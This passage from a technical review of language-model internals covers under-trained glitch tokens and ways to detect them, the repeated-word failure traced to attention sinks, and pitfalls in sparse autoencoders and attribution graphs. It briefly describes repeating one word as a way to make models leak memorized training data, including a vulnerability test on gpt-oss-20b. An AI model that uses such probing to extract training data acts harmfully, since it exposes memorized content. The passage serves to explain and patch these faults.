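where $h$ is the final vector, $p_i$ is the probability the model gave the token, and $y_i$ is 1 if the token really came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, $y_i$ is always 0, so every training step pushes its row slightly away from the current $h$. All unseen tokens get pushed in much the same direction, and the model learns to give every one of them a very low score. This would explain why GPT-3 could not say these strings even with the answer in front of it.

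### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this into a detection method.

1. They set aside tokens that no text can produce and tokens that contain only part of a character, because neither can go into an ordinary test prompt.
2. They ranked the remaining tokens by how under-trained their weights looked. For models with separate input and output tables, the indicator is the length of the input row. For models that use one table for both, it is the cosine distance between the token's row and the average row of tokens known to be unused.
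3. They took the most suspicious 2% and prompted the model to repeat each one. A token counted as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

Land and Bartolo checked their indicators directly on OLMo, a fully open model, by looking up how often each token occurred in its training data. The indicators tracked these counts across ten orders of magnitude. Prompting the model with every token in the vocabulary confirmed 191 as under-trained, and testing only the top 2% as ranked by the indicators found 175 of them.

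| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
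| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |

The best evidence for the cause comes from models that share a tokenizer. GPT-NeoX was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer and has only 10 confirmed anomalous tokens. OLMo uses that tokenizer but was trained on other text, and it has more than 170. GPT-J likewise uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on other text, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. GPT-J's list includes " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is not on the confirmed list for GPT-2.

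Some anomalous tokens come from a single file. Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German tokens in the code model StarCoder2, whose tokenizer data is public, to one source file listing the answers to a word game. Others arise because BPE keeps every intermediate merge. For example, " TheNitrome" stays in the vocabulary as a step toward " TheNitromeFan", even if it never appears without the "Fan".

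The counts are rough. In Qwen1.5, 83% of the tested candidates failed, so there are probably many more such tokens below the 2% cutoff. Mismatched text can't fully explain the counts, because Gemma 2B has four times as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 7B, though they share a vocabulary. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn a token, or may have trained on more text.

The indicators also depend on how a model was trained. Anomalous tokens were unusually close to the vocabulary's average embedding in GPT-2 small and GPT-J, but unusually far from it in GPT-2 XL. Land and Bartolo couldn't use the length of a token's input embedding for the first version of OLMo, which was trained without weight decay. Some later methods rely less on the weights. Li, Liu and colleagues still look for clusters in the embedding table, but *GlitchMiner* (Wu, 2026) searches for tokens that make the model's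 next-token prediction most uncertain.

### The " petertodd" reports

Knowing that a token is under-trained lets us predict that a model will misread it, but not what the model will output instead. The most famous case is " petertodd", a username that has its own token in GPT-3. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 to repeat it immediately, the model spelled out, letter by letter, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. Watkins later collected hundreds of outputs, in which " petertodd" tends to appear as a sinister or godlike figure and another token, " Leilan", tends to appear as a mother goddess.

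Most of this is anecdotal evidence about language models. Watkins said when introducing *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (April 2023) that it contained little analysis. The striking replies are a small share of the total, and a slightly different request for " petertodd" produced "N-U-T-M-A-N". Many of the prompts asked for poems or folktales, where gods and villains are common anyway. A fair test would have put a few hundred rare but otherwise ordinary names through the same prompts and counted how often each theme came up.

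Nobody can run that test now, since OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-3 models. Even before the withdrawal, on February 14, 2023, ChatGPT suddenly began to repeat the tokens correctly. Watkins first took this for a deliberate patch but questions that explanation in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*.

Some of the associations have an ordinary explanation. According to a reader quoted in *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, Leilan is one of five goddesses in the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. A colleague of Rumbelow and Watkins concluded that GPT-3 had been trained on the website of the person behind the username " petertodd". The two tokens may therefore be under-trained but not untrained, with a vague meaning learned from a handful of texts. How a few texts would produce such a consistent character is still unknown. OLMo would be a good model for studying this, because researchers could look up every training text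 that contains an under-trained token and compare those texts with the model's output.

Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15% of GPT-3's many thousands of replies to anomalous tokens contained the string " newcom". This is an ordinary token that GPT-3 can repeat without difficulty, and GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no such preference. The result is less famous and harder to explain, because under-training doesn't predict that so many different tokens would lead to the same one. GPT-3's embeddings were never public, so Rumbelow and Watkins couldn't check whether " newcom" has an unusual position among them.

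### DeepSeek, GPT-5 and the models of 2026

Newer models still have anomalous tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (January 2025) tested V3 by having it repeat about 70,000 of its 128,000 tokens, leaving out most of the Chinese ones. The results show the range between slightly trained and untrained tokens more clearly.

- Fragments turn into the word they belong to. "CHANTABILITY" becomes "MERCHANTABILITY".
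- Some tokens have kept part of a meaning. "kasarangang" is Cebuano for "moderate", and V3 associates it with temperature, probably because Cebuano Wikipedia often uses it for climates.
- Others seem to be blank. V3 replaces them with nothing, with a copy of the previous word, or with any word that fits the context.

The token " Nameeee" is nearly blank. When asked who John Nameeee is, V3 talked about John McCain or John the Baptist. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, sometimes treated the token as the marker that ends its private reasoning, and then mixed up reasoning and answering. An anomalous token can therefore do more damage when special markers divide a model's output into parts.

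OpenAI's recent models share problem tokens because they share a vocabulary. The model card for *gpt-oss*, OpenAI's open models, confirms that their tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Outsiders can therefore look for suspicious tokens in the gpt-oss embeddings and test them on the closed models. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025) did this with GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". It seems to have learned roughly what the token means but not how to write it. The same post asked GPT-5 to translate about 50 Chinese tokens, mostly from gambling and adult websites, four times each. GPT-5 gave no correct translation for 19 of them.

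Land and Bartolo's simplest indicator is an unusually short row, but these tokens have unusually long rows in gpt-oss. A commenter objected that many things affect a row's length, so it can't be used to determine whether a token was in the training data. That seems right, and the behavioral test is better evidence.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest counts so far. It tested every token of ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, and classified between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. But its definition is much broader than Land and Bartolo's. A token qualifies if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and models often do badly at spelling and counting because they don't receive text as individual letters.

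| Model | Fails any of the three tests | Fails repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 11.9% | 6.8% |

Even the repetition figures are far above the 0.43% that Land and Bartolo confirmed for Llama 3 8B, which has the same vocabulary size as Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues require an exact match in a single attempt, so a fragment that the model completes to a full word counts as a failure. Most of their glitch tokens are probably what Rumbelow and Watkins called "merely confused". The higher figures therefore don't show that the problem has grown since 2024.

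The repair that Tang and colleagues propose gives more evidence about the cause. They leave the model unchanged and replace each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text. For instance, one model mistook "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a fort-building game until they split the token. Undoing only the last merge that formed each token fixed about 40% of them. Searching for the best split for each token fixed 85% on average, and 82% of those that had failed the repetition test.

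Splitting a token makes spelling and counting easier in any case, so the repetition figure is the one that matters. It confirms on a large scale what the nonsense strings suggested in 2023, that the model can handle the text and the fault lies in the token. (The method has its limits, since 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8 have no alternative split.)

### Odd habits that have another cause

Strange output doesn't always come from an anomalous token. Tang and colleagues cite the post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* as evidence that anomalous tokens persist in Claude Opus 5, but the post describes a short prompt that contains only ordinary words and refers to text the user never supplied. The model seems to write the missing text itself, as a model without chat training would.

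Habits of speech are even less closely related to anomalous tokens. From GPT-5.1 on, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this to later training, when the company unknowingly gave high rewards for creature metaphors while training a "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, and the habit then spread to other modes.

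This is close to the opposite of an under-trained token, because the model had learned the word "goblin" well and had learned to use it too much. The remedies also differ. New rewards would not help a model process " Nameeee", nor would splitting tokens make "goblin" appear less often.

### When a repeated word looks like the first token

Models can also fail on ordinary tokens. When asked to repeat one word over and over, some models drift into unrelated text, and ChatGPT has revealed memorized training data this way. Researchers reported this in 2023 but had only an intuitive explanation. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues traced the failure to the circuit that creates attention sinks.

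A Llama model recognizes the first token by its unmixed attention output, since that token can attend only to itself. Now suppose a text contains $k$ other tokens followed by $n$ copies of one word. Llama's position encoding changes only queries and keys, so in the first layer all copies have the same value vector $v$. If a head at the last copy gives the other tokens a total weight of $p$, and $\bar v$ is their average value, its output is

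$$(1-p)\,v + p\,\bar v, \qquad p \le \frac{k e^{\Delta}}{k e^{\Delta}+n}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest amount by which the score of another token exceeds that of a copy. As $n$ grows, $p$ approaches zero and the output approaches $v$, which is exactly what the word would produce if it stood alone at position zero.

Yona and colleagues proved that the same convergence holds for the output of a whole transformer, and measured it in the first attention layer of Llama 2 7B. GPT-2 should be less affected, because its position vectors make the copies of a repeated token differ.

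This output triggers the usual sink circuit, which in Llama 2 7B runs through two hidden units in the second layer's feed-forward block, including unit 7890, the one with the super weight. The vectors of the repeated words therefore become nearly as long as the BOS vector, and later layers give these words the attention that normally goes to the first token. When Yona and colleagues set these units to zero, the vectors of both BOS and the repeated words became much shorter. They found corresponding units in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral.

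Their fix is more selective than deletion. It records the value of unit 7890 at the second token, which normally has no sink, and writes that value at every later position. The first token keeps its sink, but no other token can acquire one through this unit. In the examples they show, the model no longer drifts. They also found sequences without exact repetition that cause the same confusion, so a filter that only blocks repeated words would not remove the fault.

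The patch's side effects seem small. Llama 2 7B's scores on five standard tests changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 points. Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible for all three models they tested, but Mistral's scores fell on all five tests, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the patch seems to make that model slightly worse. In Llama 2, the patch probably also weakens the natural sink at the first period or line break, but the test scores suggest that the model does not need that sink.

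This is one of the more complete explanations of an odd behavior in a language model. It predicts the failure from the architecture, identifies the units involved and leads to an intervention that prevents the failure. It also helps explain why ordinary testing can miss such a fault, since natural text rarely repeats a word often enough to disrupt the circuit.

The explanation doesn't cover what the model writes once it stops repeating, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how false sinks lead to the release of training data. A model whose recent tokens all look like first tokens may behave as if a new document were starting. That would explain the change of subject, but not the exact recall of a memorized passage. The paper's own evidence of leakage is also weaker than that in the 2023 reports. In its example from Pythia 12B, whose training data is public, the output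 only paraphrases a web page from that data, and a model could write such a paragraph without having memorized anything.

There are few measurements for recent models. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a test that used repetition to try to make gpt-oss-20b leak data. The model passed 254 of 256 attempts. The test covered only the model's output, so it doesn't show whether repeated words still become sinks inside gpt-oss. Chat training might keep the model on topic even if they do.

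Even in Llama 2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" created no sinks, and Yona and colleagues suspect that other factors are involved. The formula for $p$ suggests one. Heads in Llama 2's first layer tend to attend more strongly to tokens other than the one they are computing for, which makes $\Delta$ larger. If this tendency is especially strong for a word, the rest of the text keeps its influence for longer, and the word may need more copies than the test contained. These words may instead fail to become sinks even at position zero, though that would be surprising because almost every token does in Llama models. Placing each word alone at position zero would show which explanation is right.

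## How these patterns distort interpretability tools

Interpretability tools mostly use squared errors, dot products or attention weights, and a few huge values can dominate all of them. This problem is best documented in the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, and researchers hope that each SAE feature instead represents one recognizable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

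### How an SAE works and how researchers score it

An SAE first computes a value for each of its features from the activation vector $x$, then keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. It rebuilds the vector from what is left:

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c)\right), \qquad \hat x = b+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $d_j$ is its direction, a vector of length 1, and $b$ and $c$ are constant vectors. Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used 3,072 features for the 768 channels of GPT-2, with at most 64 active at a time. Without such a limit, an SAE with more features than channels could copy its input, and training would not favor features that match recognizable concepts. Older SAEs have no fixed limit, and their training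 loss instead includes a penalty on the sum of the feature values.

Researchers usually judge an SAE by two scores. One is the variance explained, or equivalently the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb E\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation. The other measures how much a feature matters. Researchers run the model on the rebuilt vectors, set one feature to zero and record how much the loss rises. By both scores SAEs look successful. In GPT-2 they explain 99.6% of the variance, and removing a single feature can raise perplexity by 17%.

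### One direction with most of the variance

The work on compression valleys showed that a few very long vectors can make a single direction account for most of the total squared length. Variance also depends on squared values, so an SAE could explain most of the variance by reproducing only that direction.

To measure how much this distorts the score, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on a middle layer of ten models and computed the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the vectors vary most. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, the error splits into two parts:

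$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

The SAEs reproduced PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

In Qwen2.5 7B, PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the variance, and the SAE's total FVU is 0.00037. The SAE therefore explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% (0.00037/0.00112) of the variance outside PC1.

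| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained in total | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

Total error, the usual score, can even reverse a comparison between models. Of the nine models for which Delisle and Tan report both errors, Qwen2.5 7B has the lowest total error but the highest error outside PC1. The problem is mild in the two Gemma 2 models, where total error understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of 3 to 5, compared with almost 900 in Qwen.

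The problem varies within a model by layer and token. In the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, PC1 explains only 11% of the variance, as expected if late blocks cancel the massive activations. Leaving out the first token lowers PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen2.5 7B the share stays at 99.7%, so later tokens must have massive activations too.

Many public SAEs are less affected, because their developers normalized the vectors or left out the longest ones. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every vector first, and their error outside PC1 is 1.03 times the total error. In Google's Gemma Scope 2, the typical ratio is 2.1. The developers of Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, removed extremely long vectors from the training data. One of these SAEs leaves 24% of the variance unexplained on ordinary tokens. When Delisle and Tan included the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors,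 the unexplained variance rose to 102%, which is worse than predicting the average vector every time. Filtering makes the score more accurate for ordinary text, but the SAE doesn't work on the tokens that heads attend to most.

### Important features that don't recur

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points don't learn identical features. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in the second SAE. In GPT-2, about 47% of features were shared. Of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage, on average only 3 had a match in another run, although one would expect the features most important to the model to recur more often than the rest.

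The reason is that an SAE can build PC1 in many different ways. Suppose it has to reproduce the vector $1000v$, where $v$ is the PC1 direction. It could use one feature along $v$ with a value of 1,000. It could also use two features that lean 60 degrees to opposite sides of $v$, along some other direction $u$:

$$d_1 = 0.5\,v+0.87\,u, \qquad d_2 = 0.5\,v-0.87\,u$$

If both features have a value of 1,000, the $u$ parts cancel and the sum is again $1000v$. Setting the first feature to zero leaves $500v-870u$. The model then receives a large component along $u$ that was never in the original activation, so the loss may rise a lot even if $u$ means nothing to the model. Any direction perpendicular to $v$ can serve as $u$, so each training run can produce a different pair of features.

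Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. Each SAE had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features, and almost none recurred in other runs. To test whether broken cancellation causes the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature outside PC1, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the rise in loss.

The result also depends on what replaces the deleted value. When Delisle and Tan swapped a feature's nonzero values for other nonzero values of the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred, but only 27.5% of Pythia 1.4B's did. Zeroing was already a doubtful test for residual stream channels, and it seems no safer for features.

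Damage scores also partly measure how the SAE was trained, so they can't be read as a property of the model alone. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word, where it is easiest to tell whether two SAEs have found the same thing. Deleting such a feature usually lowered the model's score for the word, but how lasting the damage was depended on the SAE family, even on the same model. With one family, the word returned to within a factor of two of its old rank 96% to 98% of the time.

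### Taking the direction out

Delisle and Tan propose a correction they call bypass, which subtracts the PC1 component from every vector, trains the SAE on the remainder, and adds the component back to the output. This takes one extra number per token. For existing SAEs, they propose the simpler step of excluding features partly aligned with PC1 (a squared cosine of at least 0.01) from the importance ranking, which requires no retraining.

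| Model | All features shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50, aligned features left out | Top 50 with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47% | 6% | 78% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48% | 6% | 95% | 100% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 40% | 91% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 87% | 96% | 94% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58% | 92% | 92% | 95% |

Bypass also improved the SAEs themselves. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen2.5 7B, but by less than 5% in the other models. At tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE spends about 63 of its 64 active features on PC1, and bypass frees those features for other content. Running Qwen on the rebuilt vectors raised its loss by 0.065 with bypass and by 0.115 without it, so the error that the usual score hid did affect the model's predictions.

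A behavioral test led to the same conclusion. Delisle and Tan picked five features from the top 50 and copied their values from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse, to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5 7B never switched. With the aligned features left out, they switched 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. Gemma 2 2B switched about 65% of the time with either ranking.

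These gains are partial. Even with bypass, about half of all features don't recur, and between 11% and 28% of the variance outside PC1 remains unexplained. Language models described the top features of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen better after bypass, but described those of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B worse. Classifiers built on 20 SAE features hardly changed.

Adding the older penalty on feature values to the training loss also makes the top features recur. In the two-feature example, the values add up to 2,000, while a single feature along $v$ needs only 1,000, so the penalty favors the single feature. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of top features that recur from 6% to 95% and barely changed the error or the number of active features. SAEs that rely on the penalty alone reached at least 95% in every model tested. So the instability seems to have come with the newer training objectives,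 which researchers adopted partly because the penalty shrinks feature values.

However, features partly aligned with PC1 still made up 73% of the top 50 in the ranking after the penalty, and their total number grew from 65 to about 1,300. The difference was that the same ones now appeared in every run, so a feature can recur reliably and still be a by-product of one dominant direction.

### Features that track vector length

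An SAE uses dot products to determine which features are active, and these grow with the length of the vector. Suppose a feature has a cosine of 0.6 with a token whose vector is 10 long, and a cosine of 0.1 with one that is 100 long. The first token gets a score of 6 and the second a score of 10, although the first is a much better match. The model's own blocks don't have this problem, because normalization removes the length before the vector reaches them.

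Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced the dot product with the score

$$s = e^{\beta}\lVert x\rVert^{a}\cos(x,w)$$

(plus a constant for each feature), where $w$ is the direction the feature detects. With $a=1$ this is the ordinary dot product, and with $a=0$ only direction matters. The exponent $a$ was free to take any value during training, and in Qwen3 8B it settled at about 0.26. When each feature had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

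Both kinds of SAE explained 77% of the variance, but they had learned different features. Naihin and Stambler tested how well the best single feature could classify texts in eight tasks, such as identifying a language. Accuracy was 67% with the standard SAE and 81% with individual exponents. Of the standard SAE's 64,450 active features, 55,789 had no counterpart in the other SAE. The quarter of tokens with the longest vectors accounted for 86% of these features' activations, compared with the roughly 25% expected if activation did not depend on length.

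Naihin and Stambler conclude that only 13% of the standard SAE's features encode a direction and that the rest mainly encode length. The first claim is weak because a feature's lack of a match in another SAE proves little. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, about half of all features had no match even between two SAEs of the same kind. The evidence from where the features are active is stronger, but a feature can favor long vectors and also carry content. The standard SAE's features were also about as easy for language models to describe as the others (20% against 19%).

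The correction doesn't help everywhere. The standard SAE was 3.5 points better at classifying sentiment, and the new score lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm. In Gemma 2 2B the gain was only about 3 points. Tokens with massive activations may account for much of the effect. They are only a percent or two of all tokens, but their activation vectors are the longest, so it would help to repeat the count without them.

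### The error that remains

Even a corrected SAE leaves part of each activation unexplained. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked what this remainder consists of. They fitted the best linear map from the activation $x$ to the SAE's error and split the error in two:

$$x-\hat x = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear part}} + \underbrace{(x-\hat x-Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear part}}$$

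A linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. It could not have done this if the error were random noise. The size of the error was even more predictable, and larger SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues used only tokens after position 200, so the first token can't be responsible for these patterns.

The linear part probably contains features that the SAE has not learned, since it shrinks as SAEs get larger. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the number of features grew, if the number active per token stayed the same. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part alone left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. Both parts affect the model's predictions, since each raised the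 loss roughly in proportion to its size.

A more careful choice of feature values reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely reduced the nonlinear part. Specializing SAEs has a similar limit. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained for Gemma 2 9B on only clinical text had a smaller error than general SAEs, but a larger share of it was nonlinear.

Nobody has established whether the nonlinear part would ever disappear. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the cause of the constant is unresolved, and published figures for what SAEs leave unexplained are not interchangeable because they measure different things. Some are shares of activation variance, while others are shares of traced paths or of individual prompts, but all are called "dark matter".

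### Features that are active most of the time

SAEs are designed on the assumption that only a few features are relevant to any token, but some features are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these dense features are an accident of training. They removed the directions of all dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of the same number of ordinary features did not have this effect.

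Most dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Feature values can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some of these quantities track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, and some raise the probability of next tokens that begin with a certain letter. One pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing it made the model more certain, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the scale of the final normalization fixed. The model seems to use this direction to shrink everything else before the prediction, much as outlier dimensions may do between blocks.

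These are good examples of information that is relevant at nearly every token and so is poorly suited to a sparse description. But the removal experiment shows only that dense features come from something in the activations, and a dominant first principal component (PC1) would produce the same result. Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues did find dense features that mainly reconstruct PC1.

Delisle and Tan's data suggest that such features can be common. Their SAE for Qwen2.5 7B had about 100 features partly aligned with PC1. About 27 of the 64 features active on an ordinary token came from this group, so each feature in the group was active on roughly a quarter of ordinary tokens on average. In GPT-2, only about 3 of the 64 features active on an ordinary token were partly aligned with PC1. Researchers have to test in each model whether a dense feature represents something useful.

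### Error terms in attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the model computed them. Researchers study the computation with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. Replacing the feed-forward blocks with transcoders lets researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influence each other and the predicted token.

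Because transcoders are imperfect, the graph needs error terms. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that, for a given prompt, researchers add the exact difference between each block's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The patched model then behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt, since the differences would be wrong for any other. An error term shows that some influence passed through a block, but not what that influence was.

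Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. As *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them, completeness is the share of the influence on each node that comes from features or input tokens instead of error terms, with more weight for nodes that affect the output more, and replacement is the share of paths from input to output that pass only through features. Replacement is stricter. If error terms supplied a tenth of the influence on every node, completeness would be 90%, but only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the influence along five-step paths would avoid error terms.

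The latest transcoders still have large errors. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for all 36 layers of Qwen3 8B, with features from one layer able to contribute to the outputs of later ones. The usual method, which keeps the same number of features active in every layer, left 32% of the variance unexplained. Fixing only the total and letting the number vary by layer reduced this to 27%, and the resulting graphs had better completeness and replacement scores. The middle layers were the hardest. In layers 15 to 19, the usual method left more than 40% of the variance unexplained, and the new method lowered this by less than two percentage points.

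Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens with extremely long vectors, almost all of them first tokens, in both training and evaluation. This is reasonable, because those tokens would otherwise dominate the score. But every prompt has a first token, and transcoders trained without such tokens may reproduce it as badly as Qwen Scope does. If so, a graph that included the first token would have to assign much of what the model produces there, including the massive activations behind the sink, to error terms.

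Some researchers avoid the problem by using the model's own neurons, which reproduce a feed-forward block exactly when all are kept. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared these neurons with transcoders at 10 to 100 active units. Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had a higher replacement score than the neurons, but transcoders trained with TopK did not. It is therefore worth checking whether a transcoder improves on the neurons before relying on its graph.

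### Attention maps

Attention maps are easier to misread than SAEs. A token with a high attention weight may add little to a head's output, because its contribution also depends on its value vector, and many sinks have short value vectors. Suppose the first token gets 90% of the attention and has a value vector of length 0.02, while a noun gets 5% and has a value vector of length 1. The first token contributes 0.018 to the output and the noun contributes 0.05, almost three times as much, despite its much lower weight on the map.

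Leaving the sink out and rescaling the other weights to sum to 100% creates a different error. A head that gives 99% of its attention to the sink and 0.5% to each of two other tokens would appear to divide its attention evenly between those two, when it is nearly switched off. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector, measured after the output matrix is applied, avoids both errors. It also doesn't require assuming that every sink is idle, which would be wrong for the broadcasting sinks that Fesser and colleagues found in an image model.

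Even a corrected map shows only what a head adds to the residual stream. Later blocks may not use it or may cancel it, so researchers still need to change the head's output and measure the effect.

### Correcting distortions nobody has found

All of these distortions have at least a partial remedy, and most remedies add little overhead. Naihin and Stambler's new score increases the parameter count by less than 0.1%. OpenAI's normalization largely avoided the PC1 problem before anyone documented it. The known distortions are therefore a reason to use better methods rather than give up on SAEs.

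The history is less reassuring. Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that one channel can dominate a similarity measure, and massive activations had been well documented since 2024. Researchers still relied on variance explained for years before Delisle and Tan showed how much error it can hide. Each correction also fixes only a problem someone has already identified, and we can infer little from the number solved so far about how many are left.

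How researchers found the known distortions is a better guide. Comparing training runs exposed the tiles because they differed between runs. The same comparison could not have exposed length tracking, since every SAE that uses a dot product shares that bias. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) gives another example, from changing features to influence a model's writing. In some settings, the variety of words fell to a third of its normal level, and only a measure of word variety revealed the damage. The usual automatic checks look for loops and abnormal length, and they flagged no degenerate text in those settings.

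The most general safeguard is probably to test whether researchers can use a tool to change the model's behavior in a way they predicted. The test with "is" and "are" would have revealed a problem with the importance ranking even if nobody had heard of massive activations. But it worked because everyone knows which verb form is correct, and researchers usually have no known answer to check against when they use an SAE to look for something new.

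## Whether the anomalies show that models are poorly understood

Shangwen Sun and colleagues begin their paper on massive activations and attention sinks by noting that researchers still understand little about many of the computations inside language models. One can turn the patterns themselves into an argument for this view:

1. The patterns are large, common and sometimes essential to the model.
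2. Nobody predicted them, and researchers found them by accident.
3. Their explanations are still partial or disputed.
4. If the most conspicuous things inside a model went unexplained for years, subtler things are probably unexplained too.
5. So current understanding of models is thin.

The conclusion is probably true, but this argument is a weak reason to believe it, because the step from easily noticed patterns to subtle ones is doubtful. There is also more direct evidence for the conclusion.

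### Size and importance

The patterns are large and common, and a finished model can depend on them. Setting four values to zero makes Llama 2 7B useless. But when Sun and colleagues trained models of the same size from scratch, the models did well with almost any amount of either pattern. Among the versions with a perplexity of 10.0 or 10.1, the sink rate ranged from 5.8% to 69.3%, and the largest activation from 92 to 38,470.

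The largest value in a model is also less special than it looks. McClendon and colleagues took a model with 51 million parameters and made the sink token's vector too long, either by enlarging its largest channel alone or by enlarging its 16 largest channels together. Further training removed 73% of the excess length in one case and 71% in the other, so training seems to respond to the length of the whole vector and not to the record value. In Pythia 410M, partway through training, removing a single top channel lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing the top three together lowered it by 0.08. (The result for the small model may not carry over to fully trained models, where a few channels tower over the rest.)

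The patterns still matter, because anyone who wants to understand Llama 2 has to understand its patterns, even if another model could do without them. The training experiments are better evidence against the claim that the patterns are poorly understood. Researchers can now suppress sinks or massive activations separately by changing a model's design, and being able to produce or remove a pattern at will is one of the two tests of an explanation.

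### Accidental discoveries

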